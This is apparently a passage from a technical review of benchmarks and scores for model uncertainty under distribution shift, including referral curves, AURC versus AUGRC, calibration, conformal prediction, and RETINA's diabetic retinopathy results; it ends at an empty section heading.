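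WILDS lacks uncertainty scores, but other researchers have added them. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, uses three of the WILDS datasets to test calibration. Fishyscapes does better on this goal because, besides average precision, it reports the share of ordinary pixels a method flags when set to catch 95% of the foreign ones. The lowest share on the real obstacles was 22.1%. If about 3 pixels in every 1,000 are foreign, then at that rate only about one flagged pixel in 78 would be foreign, too few for a car to rely on when deciding whether to brake.

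Even the Shifts suites test only whether a model's uncertainty correlates with its errors, not whether anyone can act on that uncertainty, as Malinin and colleagues acknowledge. They do not know how best to show a doctor the uncertainty at each point in a brain scan without distracting from the scan, or how a ship's route planner should use an uncertain power estimate.

### Expert knowledge in the data and the scores

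The usual score for marking lesions is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's marking and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two markings. Suppose a model finds every point of a lesion and wrongly adds 100 more. If the lesion has 10,000 points, the score is 0.995, but if it has 100 points, the score is 0.67. Patients with more disease therefore get higher scores, and a model could seem better at one hospital only because the patients there are sicker. Malinin and colleagues used a version of the coefficient that removes this link between the amount of disease and the score.

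Experts can also catch errors in the data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a table of German bank customers that researchers have used widely since 1994 to predict who is a bad credit risk. The table's documentation mixes up or misdescribes the categories of eight variables, including housing type. A statistician traced the papers behind the data and donated a corrected version in 2019. Before then, anyone who interpreted a model through those variables could have drawn conclusions about the wrong group of customers.

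Koh and colleagues chose their datasets and scores with specialists in each field. For wildlife cameras, they average the score over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. Their tumour score is less suitable because it is plain accuracy, which weights a missed tumour the same as a false alarm. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) uses the same slides but treats missed tumours as the most serious error, and reports measures that pathologists can interpret, including calibration.

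### A rule on tuning with shifted data

If researchers can see both the ordinary and the unusual test images, they can train a program to tell them apart. This program will look like a good uncertainty method but fail on unusual images it has not seen. Blum and colleagues therefore published only 30 photographs with pasted objects and 100 with real obstacles, for tuning but not for training. They kept the larger test sets hidden and ran the entrants' programs themselves. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) followed this procedure, using the public photographs to choose which version of its network to submit.

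Other suites have different rules on tuning with shifted data. WILDS supplies a separate shifted set for tuning, which in the tumour task comes from a fifth hospital. Shifts also has a shifted development set, which in the driving task includes scenes from three further towns, but the labels that describe each shift are meant only for analysis. Band and colleagues tuned their methods both with and without shifted photographs and based their main results on tuning without them. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a successor benchmark for vehicle motion, is the strictest and keeps shifted data out of both training and validation.

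The choice of tuning data can change the result. In experiments on DomainBed, an earlier collection, tuning on in-domain data gave better performance under shift than tuning on shifted data. Koh and colleagues found that shifted data did as well or better on WILDS, perhaps because its datasets tend to draw on many more sources, such as separate cameras or hospitals. Results also differ between shifted hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a tumour network was right on 96.6% of new patches from its training hospitals, but on 78.7% and 67.3% at the two hospitals held out. Testing only at the first of these would have overestimated accuracy at the second by about 11 percentage points.

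### Tuned baselines, several seeds and bounded cost

Chance can distort comparisons, as the length of training did on the UCI tables. In the WILDS tumour task, plain training averaged 70.3% accuracy at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. Three methods designed to withstand shifts averaged 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, with standard deviations at least as large, so a comparison based on one run of each method could have ranked the four in almost any order.

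The special methods clearly beat plain training on only one WILDS dataset, which concerns toxic online comments. For two of the three methods, the gain came from a detail of the code that showed the models more comments from under-represented groups. Without a carefully run baseline, the researchers might have credited the methods themselves.

The first Shifts suite had narrower baselines. Malinin and colleagues tested single models and ensembles, but not training methods that need to know where each example came from. Ensembles usually helped, but on the driving test, combining five networks improved the R-AUC of one design from 12.91 to 10.57 and worsened that of another from 14.32 to 15.16.

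Careful comparison takes a lot of computing. Band and colleagues tried more than 400 configurations for RETINA, which took over 100 days on Google's specialised chips and 20 on graphics processors. They note that researchers short of computing power often compare an ensemble of one method with a single network of another. On RETINA's American photographs, a deep ensemble of three networks has an AUC of 90.3%, against 88.5% for one network trained with function-space variational inference, a newer Bayesian method. An ensemble of three networks trained with the newer method also reaches 90.3%, so the deep ensemble's apparent advantage came from the number of networks.

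A benchmark can limit the computation required by fixing the network and the number of copies. WILDS provides a default network for each dataset and reserves its main ranking for entries that use that network and no outside data. OpenMIBOOD focuses on methods that work on an already trained network.

### Where the goals conflict

Realism makes a benchmark harder to use. The tumour slides come from a challenge that included judging the lymph nodes of whole patients. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into 455,954 small squares and balanced the classes, so that the task would suit any image classifier. This made the task less realistic, because pathologists do not diagnose a patient from one square. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) records that the 85,054 test squares come from only ten slides at one hospital, so they amount to far fewer than 85,054 independent cases. The task is still standard,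 and *HypCBC* (2026) used it alongside a retinal test built from four public collections with different cameras and patients.

Real data also have gaps. Ships rarely sail fast in a storm, so a network may learn a false link between weather and speed that tests on ordinary voyages would not expose. Malinin and colleagues therefore used a physics model to generate 2.5 million combinations of conditions, both common and rare. An ensemble of formula-based models had an error of 1,204 kW on these data, against 1,427 kW for ordinary neural networks. On the real shifted data, the formula-based ensemble did worse, with an error of 2,341 kW against 1,928 kW for the neural networks. The artificial data are useful here as a supplement to the real test.

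Public data let anyone repeat an experiment, but test images can also end up in training data. *HypCBC*, for example, trains on the same Indian collection that RETINA uses as its shifted test, so its network could not then be fairly evaluated on that test. Keeping the test data private prevents this but is less convenient. Researchers must submit a program to have it tested on the private Lausanne brain scans. *Self-supervised Brain Lesion Generation for Effective Data Augmentation of Medical Images* (2024) used only the public scans, so its method was not evaluated on the largest test of performance at a new hospital.

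Blum and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by collecting new objects every three months and rerunning all submitted programs. New data cannot leak into old programs, but scores from different rounds are not comparable if the pasting technique also changes. Their fixed sets allow comparison over time but become less useful as developers tune programs to them. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.1% on the real obstacles, up from a best of 34.3% in 2019. This is great progress on that test, but progress on roads in general may be smaller. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a rival benchmark, had already criticised the public obstacle photographs for showing objects of similar size in similar places.

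Scores that suit one field are hard to compare with those of another. WILDS judges satellite images by the worst region and product reviews by the user at the tenth percentile, so averaging the two makes little sense. R-AUC has the same form in every Shifts task, but its units are those of the underlying error, such as squared kilowatts for the ship. *ControlledShifts* instead uses two ratios, one comparing a model with a naive predictor and the other comparing it with the same model trained without the shift. Ratios have no units, but they depend on the chosen reference, and a 10% improvement can matter far more in one task than in another. Comparing findings is safer than comparing scores. Malinin and colleagues recommend this approach, giving more weight to results that hold across all the Shifts tasks than to a result from one.

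| Goal | WILDS | Fishyscapes | Shifts and Shifts 2.0 | RETINA | OpenMIBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task in earnest | Varied; tumour task uses small patches | Unknown objects on the road | Mostly; weather is a stand-in | Eye screening | Cells, surgical tools, dementia |
| Shift from the world | Yes, but only harmful ones | Real obstacles and pasted objects | Yes, plus simulated ship data | Country and severity of disease | New scanners, procedures and diseases |
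| Score from the decision | Task scores, no uncertainty | Missed objects and false alarms | Error left after consulting a person | Performance after referral | Detection of unfamiliar images only |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists helped choose data and scores | New pixel labels for real obstacles | Lesion score adjusted for disease load | Eye-care and medical advisers | Clinical diagnoses close to scan date |
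| Tuning on shifted data | Yes, on a separate set | Small public set, hidden test | Yes, but shift labels only for analysis | Both settings tested | Yes, on separate sets |
| Baselines and seeds | Plain and special training, at least 3 runs | Many methods, one figure each | Mainly ensembles, 3 to 10 members | Many methods, at least 6 seeds | 24 methods |
| Limits on cost | Default networks | Marks methods that need retraining | Small ensembles, no common size | Equal ensemble sizes, but costly tuning | Mostly no retraining |

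## How is the quality of a model's uncertainty scored?

A clinic uses a model's uncertainty to choose which cases a doctor should check, so the most direct test is to simulate that choice. RETINA does this for every possible referral rate and plots the results as a referral curve.

### The referral curve

The procedure needs a trained model and a set of test cases with known answers.

1. Run the model on every case and record its prediction and its uncertainty.
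2. Sort the cases from most to least uncertain.
3. Choose a referral rate, such as 20%, and remove that share of cases from the top of the list.
4. Score the model on the cases that remain, for example by accuracy or AUC.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every referral rate, and plot the score against the rate.

Only the order in which uncertainty ranks the cases matters here, not the size of the values. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 photographs and 100 errors to three models and shows their accuracy. The first model assigns higher uncertainty to every error than to any correct prediction. The second assigns uncertainty at random, and the third assigns its lowest uncertainty to its errors.

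| Uncertainty | None referred | 5% referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful | 90% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 87.5% | 80% |

The perfect curve reaches 100% when the referral rate equals the error rate. Random referral gives a flat line, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline. The harmful curve is worse than random because referral removes only correct predictions, although Band and colleagues call random uncertainty the worst possible.

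A clinic that needs 95% accuracy can read off the lowest referral rate that achieves it and use that rate to estimate its specialists' workload. If its specialists can check at most 20% of cases, it can instead read off the accuracy at a 20% referral rate. Both estimates assume that future patients resemble the test cases.

On the harmful curve, accuracy falls from 90% to 80% only because the model keeps 500 cases instead of 1,000. The number of undetected errors stays at 100.

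### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number to summarize the whole curve. They can count the remaining errors in two ways. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the model keeps. Generalized risk divides the same errors by all cases, including those the model refers. When the harmful model refers half the cases, its selective risk is 20% and its generalized risk is 10%.

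Sort $N$ predictions from surest to least sure, and let $e_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the model keeps the $k$ surest, the two risks are

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of $R_k$ over all $N$ coverage levels. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the same average of $G_k$. Lower is better for both.

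Suppose a model makes five predictions which, from surest to least sure, are right, wrong, right, right and wrong.

| Cases kept | Errors among them | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.297 (AURC) | 0.20 (AUGRC) |

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They argue that selective risk suits a patient whose result the model has already kept, because it is the chance that this result is wrong. Generalized risk applies to a patient who has just arrived. It is the chance that the model will misread the photograph and keep the case, so nobody catches the mistake. AUGRC averages that chance over all referral rates. R-AUC, which Malinin and colleagues used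 in the Shifts benchmarks, measures the same area when every error counts as 1.

Published AURC values depend on how the area is calculated. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the plain average above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the range, which would give the five predictions an AURC of 0.321 instead of 0.297. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but two values can be compared safely only if they come from the same formula.

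### Why a few confident errors can decide the result

An error at position $j$ in the list raises the selective risk at every coverage level from $j$ upward. It therefore adds $\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{j}+\frac{1}{j+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$ to AURC, but only $\frac{N-j+1}{N^2}$ to AUGRC. In a test of 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the list, and twice as much to AUGRC. On RETINA's 42,670 American test photographs, the ratio would be about 16 for AURC and still 2 for AUGRC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the AURC weight as a logarithm that grows without limit towards the most confident predictions.

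AURC gives extra weight to confident errors, which one could defend because they are the dangerous kind. But that weight comes from coverage levels at which the model decides only a handful of cases, and no clinic would use a program that way. Suppose a clinic ranks 1,000 patients from most to least confident prediction and refers the last 20% to a specialist. Errors at positions 1 and 700 are then equally bad, because the specialist sees neither patient.

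Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a score of this kind, and AURC fails two. The first it fails is monotonicity, which means the score should improve if either the accuracy or the ranking improves while the other stays the same. The second is that the quality of the ranking should depend on how many swaps separate the order from a perfect one. The other three require a score to reflect both accuracy and ranking, work with any measure of uncertainty, and allow errors of different sizes.

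Reordering the five predictions above as right, right, wrong, wrong, right shows the problem. Accuracy is still 60%, and the right prediction is still the more confident one in four of the six right-wrong pairs. AUGRC stays at 0.20, but AURC falls from 0.297 to 0.247. In a similar example with 20 predictions, Traub and colleagues found that a model with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had the better AURC.

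This also happens with real data. On the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy from MC dropout with a score from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain when unsure. Deep Gamblers had the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but MC dropout had the better AURC. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors, and four very confident ones caused the first peaks in its selective risk. Both methods made their most confident errors on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes. Some of RETINA's photographs also have wrong grades.

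The measure of uncertainty that ranks best often depends on the score used. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 measures on six datasets and repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set to check that it was stable. On five of the datasets, AUGRC and AURC produced different top threes. Several of the team had recommended AURC as the main score two years earlier, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022).

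AUGRC also has a simple relation to familiar quantities. If $a$ is the accuracy and $A$ is the chance that a random correct prediction is surer than a random wrong one, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is half the probability that, for two cases drawn at random, the model is wrong on both, or is wrong on one and more confident in that one. Traub and colleagues leave out the half in their text, although their formula requires it. For the five predictions, $a = 0.6$ and $A = 4/6$, which gives 0.16. This is lower than the plain average of 0.20 because the formula joins the points with straight lines. Here too, the gap closes as the test set grows.

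AUGRC still averages over every referral rate, including rates a particular hospital would never use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range when that range is known. *When should we trust the annotation?* also reports a more practical number, the largest coverage that keeps the error rate below a chosen target.

### When accuracy and AUC disagree

The curve also depends on the score used in step 4 of the procedure. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and refers the 700 whose predictions are most uncertain. Of the 300 it keeps, 280 are healthy and 20 have eye disease. The model's scores for both groups fall in the same range, far below the threshold, so it classifies all 300 as healthy.

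The model's accuracy is 280 out of 300, or 93.3%. Its AUC is 0.5, because a diseased eye is no more likely than a healthy one to get the higher score. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it detects, is zero. The model confidently missed every remaining case of disease despite its high accuracy.

Band and colleagues similarly found that, on the Indian photographs, referring 70% of cases raised MC dropout's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.2% but lowered its AUC from 94.0% to 65.3%.

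AUC is not enough by itself either. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the model classifies every diseased eye as healthy. It is also erratic when only a few diseased eyes remain, and undefined when none do. A benchmark should therefore also report the sensitivity among the kept cases and the number of diseased eyes they include.

### Scores for the probabilities themselves

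Referral curves don't measure whether the model's probabilities are correct, which a doctor also needs to know when telling a patient that the chance of disease is 30%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence (*ShiftGuard* uses 15 of equal width) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

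$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If half of the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 but 80% of those are right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of those are right, the ECE is 0.05. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin, so the ECE can be low even when some probabilities are poorly calibrated.

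The Brier score and the log-likelihood assess each prediction separately. The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability of disease and $y$ is 1 for a diseased eye and 0 for a healthy one. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Researchers often reverse its sign so that lower is better, as with the Brier score, and call the result the log loss. A model gets the best expected value of either score by stating the true probabilities.

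Log loss penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If a model gives a diseased eye a 0.01 probability of disease, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 0.0001, the squared error is still about 1, but the log loss doubles to 9.2. At zero, the log loss would be infinite, so *ShiftGuard* raises any probability below $10^{-15}$ to that value, which limits the loss on one case to about 34.5.

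Both scores reflect a model's calibration and its ability to tell cases apart. In a set of 1,000 eye photographs, 190 show disease. The model described earlier gives every photograph a 0.19 probability of disease. A second model gives 0.3 to every healthy eye and 0.4 to every diseased one. Both models classify every eye as healthy, because no probability reaches 0.5.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC | Accuracy with 19% referred |
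|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 for every eye | 0 | 0.154 | 0.486 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.3 if healthy, 0.4 if diseased | 0.357 | 0.141 | 0.463 | 1 | 100% |

The second model is very poorly calibrated, but it refers exactly the 190 diseased eyes because a probability of 0.4 is closer to 0.5 than 0.3 is. The first model has a much better ECE even though it is useless for referral, while the two models have nearly the same Brier score and log loss.

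*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a model's curve and the perfect one into contributions from noise in the data, the network's limits, ranking errors and finite sample size, plus a remainder. Temperature scaling can improve the probabilities but does not change the ranking errors.

Calibration can still reveal a problem that a referral curve would miss. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes how a dishonest operator could make a model falsely uncertain about chosen people to refuse them service, while its accuracy stays high. The model would be right about those people more often than its stated confidence implies, and a calibration audit can look for this mismatch.

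Out-of-distribution detection, the kind of test in OpenMIBOOD, measures whether uncertainty is higher on data from a new source than on in-domain data. Researchers calculate the AUC for telling the two apart by their uncertainty. Jaeger and colleagues use the example of a network trained to tell apes from bears to show how this differs from detecting errors. The network scores better on the usual test if it is uncertain about an ape of a breed absent from the training data, even when it classifies the ape correctly, and if it is certain about an ordinary bear, even when it mistakes the bear for an ape.

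### A guarantee instead of a score

Split conformal prediction takes any trained model, replaces its single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. To get a 90% guarantee, a clinic could proceed as follows.

1. Set aside 99 photographs with known grades that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate how badly the model did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
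3. Sort these 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, include every answer for which 1 minus the model's probability is at or below the cutoff.

In general, with $n$ photographs and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the cutoff is the value at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, with the position rounded up. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph with a 95% probability of disease gets only "diseased". One with a 60% probability gets both "diseased" and "healthy", and the clinic can refer that patient. A cutoff below 0.5 can also produce an empty set, which is another reason to refer.

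The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's value is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, but a poor model gives larger sets, so the size of the sets is a better measure of quality than the guarantee. Statisticians call the 90% "coverage", which here does not mean the share of cases that the model keeps.

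Patients drawn at random from one population are exchangeable, but patients photographed later with a different camera may not be exchangeable with them. The 90% coverage guarantee can then fail, and the method would not detect this. The clinic would need new graded photographs from that camera.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all patients. If 19% of patients have disease, the sets can reach 90% coverage overall while containing the correct label for 98% of healthy patients but only 56% of diseased ones. Calculating a separate cutoff for each class gives each its own guarantee, if the clinic has enough photographs from patients with disease to calculate theirs.

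### When some errors matter more than others

Every score so far treats a missed case of severe disease and a false alarm equally or almost equally. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that AURC cannot distinguish two models whose errors fall at the same positions in the confidence ranking, however much the errors differ in the harm they cause. The same is true of any score that uses only the order of right and wrong answers.

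In the example with five predictions, suppose that one model's confident error is a false alarm and its doubtful error is a missed case of severe disease. A second model makes the same two errors, but is confident in the missed case and doubtful about the false alarm. Referring one case in five catches the missed disease for the first model but only the false alarm for the second. AURC is 0.297 for both. AUGRC can distinguish them if $e_i$ is a weight for the severity of an error instead of 1. With a weight of 1 for the false alarm and 10 for the missed disease, AUGRC is 0.56 for the first model and 1.64 for the second.

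The penalties for errors and refusals also change which cases a model should refer. Lei and colleagues, whose experiments concern language models, give a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a penalty of $L$ and an unnecessary refusal a penalty of $C$. The model should answer when its probability of being right is at least $(L-C)/(1+L)$. If the penalty for refusal is 2, the required probability is 50% when the penalty for an error is 5 and 86% when it is 20, so a single threshold for all cases is wrong when the penalties differ.

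Deciding how heavily to penalize each error is the hard part. Lei and colleagues had language models judge which errors would do the most and least harm, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from human judges. A hospital would have to choose and defend its own penalties.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, avoid setting a price for each error by working with classes of disease. They divide the epistemic uncertainty among the possible grades, so that a clinic can refer patients according to the model's doubt about the serious ones. If $\mu_k$ is the average probability of grade $k$ over many sampled networks and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of that probability, the share of grade $k$ is

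$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}$$

These shares add up to approximately the mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Dividing by $\mu_k$ matters for rare grades, because a probability that averages 0.01 cannot have a variance above about 0.01. If a rare grade's probability averages 0.06 and a common grade's averages 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.06, their shares are 0.03 and 0.003.

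Toure and Stephens tested this on 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections. They treated moderate or worse retinopathy as critical. Among the critical cases that the model kept rather than referred, they measured the share it misclassified as less serious. Averaged over all coverage levels, this share was 0.436 when they chose referrals by mutual information. It fell by 34.7%, to 0.285, when they used the larger $C_k$ of the two critical classes. Total entropy, RETINA's measure, gave 0.604.

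Much of that gain comes from referral rates that few clinics could manage. With 20% of cases referred, the network still missed 30.2% of the critical cases it kept, down from 33.9%. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a program that labeled every eye diseased would get a perfect result.

The ranking of the measures also depended on how the researchers approximated the Bayesian network. With MC dropout, the same use of $C_k$ hardly improved on mutual information (0.419 against 0.425). A different combination of the class uncertainties did far better, at 0.197. This measure rises when probability moves between a safe grade and a critical one from one sampled network to the next. It was also the best measure with a deep ensemble, at 0.223, although it did much worse than $C_k$ in the main experiment.

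## How does the RETINA benchmark test eye screening, and what did it find?

RETINA plots referral curves for two changes that a screening program could face after training. In the first, the patients have more severe disease than any in the training set. In the second, the patients live in another country and the photographs come from a different camera.

### The photographs

The American photographs come from EyePACS, a collection released for a public competition in 2015. According to *Enhancing Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Accuracy through Dual Attention Mechanism in Deep Learning* (2025), they were taken with several kinds of camera at primary care sites in California and elsewhere in the United States. RETINA uses 35,126 of them for training, 10,906 for tuning and 42,670 for testing. A medical expert graded each photograph, but Band and colleagues acknowledge that some grades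 are wrong, and the review *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) calls the grading inconsistent. When a model confidently classifies a mislabelled photograph correctly, the benchmark therefore counts the answer as a confident error.

The Indian photographs come from a 2019 competition dataset called APTOS. *Addressing High Class Imbalance in Multi-Class Diabetic Retinopathy Severity Grading* (2025) reports that Aravind Eye Hospital supplied all 3,662, which range from 474 by 358 pixels to 3,388 by 2,588. RETINA tests on 2,929 and keeps the other 733 for tuning experiments. The Indian photographs are noisier than the American ones, with blur, dim backgrounds and odd effects around the edge of the retina.

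The two collections also differ in how much disease they contain. The table gives the share of photographs at each grade, as Band and colleagues report it.

| Grade | American | Indian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 73.7% | 49.3% |
| 1, mild | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| 2, moderate | 14.8% | 27.3% |
| 3, severe | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| 4, proliferative | 2.2% | 8.1% |

About 19% of the American eyes and 41% of the Indian ones are at grade 2 or above. Calling every eye healthy would therefore be right 81% of the time in the American test and 59% in the Indian one, so 86% accuracy is a better result in the Indian test.

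Before training, Band and colleagues prepared every photograph using the method from the winning entry in the American competition. They resized it so that the retina had a radius of 300 pixels, subtracted the average colour around each point, and cropped the edges. The subtraction removes broad differences in lighting and leaves small details such as bleeds. How much it removes depends on the width of the area averaged, and this setting turned out to matter.

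### Twelve ways to get an uncertainty

Every method in RETINA uses ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, so differences in the results should come from the methods. The baseline is a plain network with one fixed setting of its weights. MC dropout and mean-field inference work as described earlier, and three newer relatives of mean-field inference join them:

- Radial mean-field inference draws a random direction in the space of weights and, separately, a distance from the centre. This makes the training signal less noisy.
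- Function-space variational inference penalises departures in the network's outputs instead of its weights. RETINA applies it with uncertain weights in the last layer only.
- The rank-1 method keeps one fixed table of weights per layer and multiplies it by a pattern built from two random lists of numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2,000 uncertain numbers instead of a million.

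Band and colleagues also built an ensemble of three networks for each of these six methods, making twelve entries in total. The ensemble of plain networks is the standard deep ensemble. Methods with random weights averaged five predictions per network.

Diseased eyes are the minority, so the team gave them more weight in training. They divided each photograph's contribution by its class's share of the current batch. In a batch of 64 with 12 diseased eyes, each diseased eye counts about four times as much as a healthy one, and the two classes have equal influence overall. Using fixed weights for the whole training set worked less well.

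For each method and test, the team tried at least 32 combinations of settings, kept the one with the best AUC on the American tuning set, and retrained it from six random seeds. Single-network results are averages over those six networks. Ensemble results are averages over six random choices of three networks from the same six. Because the ensembles share members, their small reported spreads understate how much the results would vary with newly trained networks.

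### Severity Shift: disease worse than any in training

Severe disease is rare, so a developer may have few examples of it. To imitate this, Band and colleagues removed all 1,581 photographs at grades 3 and 4 from the training set, which left 33,545. They tested the networks on 40,727 American photographs at grades 0 to 2 and, separately, on 3,524 at grades 3 and 4, made up of the 1,581 removed from training and 1,943 from the original test set.

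Every eye in the severe set is diseased, so AUC is undefined and accuracy equals sensitivity. A program that labeled every eye "diseased" would have 100% accuracy on this set but only about 15% on grades 0 to 2. The severe results therefore mean little unless they are read alongside the results on those grades.

| Method (single networks unless stated) | Accuracy on grades 0–2 | Severe eyes found, none referred | Half referred | 70% referred |
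|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 90.5% | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Deep ensemble (three networks) | 89.3% | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Plain network | 87.9% | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Mean-field inference | 87.8% | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Function-space inference | 89.5% | 68.6% | 88.5% | 99.6% |
| Rank-1 | 88.3% | 67.5% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| Radial mean-field | 86.7% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

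MC dropout did best in both tests, so it did not find severe eyes merely by calling more eyes diseased. With half the severe eyes referred, it missed about 9 of the remaining 1,762, while the plain network missed about 120 and radial mean-field inference about 720. Band and colleagues write that MC dropout reaches 100% accuracy at a referral rate near 50%, almost 20 percentage points earlier than the plain network. The averages in the table are slightly lower, at 99.5% for MC dropout with 50% referred and 98.6% for the plain network with 70% referred.

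All four other variational methods found fewer severe eyes than the plain network when half were referred. The gap is large for radial mean-field inference, but for mean-field inference it is within the variation between seeds. Band and colleagues also plotted uncertainty separately for each grade. The plain network, the rank-1 method and mean-field inference had low uncertainty on many of the severe eyes they got wrong, so a referral system would have sent those patients home.

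Band and colleagues attribute MC dropout's success to its ability to measure epistemic uncertainty, which a plain network lacks. The deep ensemble is evidence against this explanation, because it also measures epistemic uncertainty but caught no more of the severe cases than the plain network and did worse once half the eyes were referred. MC dropout was also 12 points ahead before any eyes were referred, which suggests that training with dropout produced a better classifier. Filos and colleagues had separated the effect of dropout training from the effect of uncertainty by running their dropout networks with dropout turned off. RETINA's plain network was trained separately, so comparing it with MC dropout can't show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty.

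The low detection rates are partly due to the choice of threshold. When Band and colleagues added the severe eyes to the rest of the test set, the plain network's AUC rose from 82.0% to 86.3%. Together with the number of eyes at each grade, these figures imply that a random severe eye scored higher than a random eye at grade 0 or 1 about 94% of the time. Even so, a quarter of the severe eyes fell below the threshold and were classified as healthy. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

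An experiment on image preparation shows how the all-diseased test can mislead. When the team averaged colour over a much wider area, MC dropout found 93.5% of the severe eyes instead of 86.4%, but its accuracy on grades 0 to 2 fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. A program that called all the grade 0 to 2 eyes healthy would get about 85%. Band and colleagues describe the higher detection rate as better performance, but the network had probably become more likely to call any eye diseased.

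### Country Shift: from American to Indian photographs

For Country Shift, the team trained the networks on all 35,126 American training photographs, including the severe ones, and tested them on the 42,670 American and 2,929 Indian test photographs.

Referral worked as intended on the American photographs, where MC dropout was the best single-network method at every referral rate reported. Its AUC rose from 91.4% to 95.3% with half the patients referred, but the Indian results were very different.

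| Method | American AUC, none referred | Indian AUC: none, 50%, 70% referred | Indian accuracy: none, 50%, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4 | 92.2, 80.1, 55.4 | 86.2, 87.6, 85.4 |
| MC dropout | 91.4 | 94.0, 87.4, 65.3 | 86.8, 88.1, 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 94.2, 91.2, 67.4 | 87.5, 92.4, 90.1 |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.3 | 94.6, 90.7, 74.1 | 88.9, 91.1, 89.8 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.5 | 94.1, 94.9, 92.4 | 88.3, 93.5, 93.8 |
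| Mean-field ensemble | 85.4 | 93.2, 94.9, 94.2 | 87.0, 93.7, 94.0 |

Before any referral, every method had a higher AUC in India than in the United States. The plain network's AUC in India fell from 92.2% to 80.1% with half the patients referred, and to 55.4% with 70% referred, which is little better than chance. The mean-field ensemble's AUC stayed steady, at 93.2% with no referrals, 94.9% with half the patients referred and 94.2% with 70% referred. That ensemble was among the weakest methods on the American photographs, so anyone choosing by those results would have rejected the method that performed best on the Indian ones.

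### The NHS threshold

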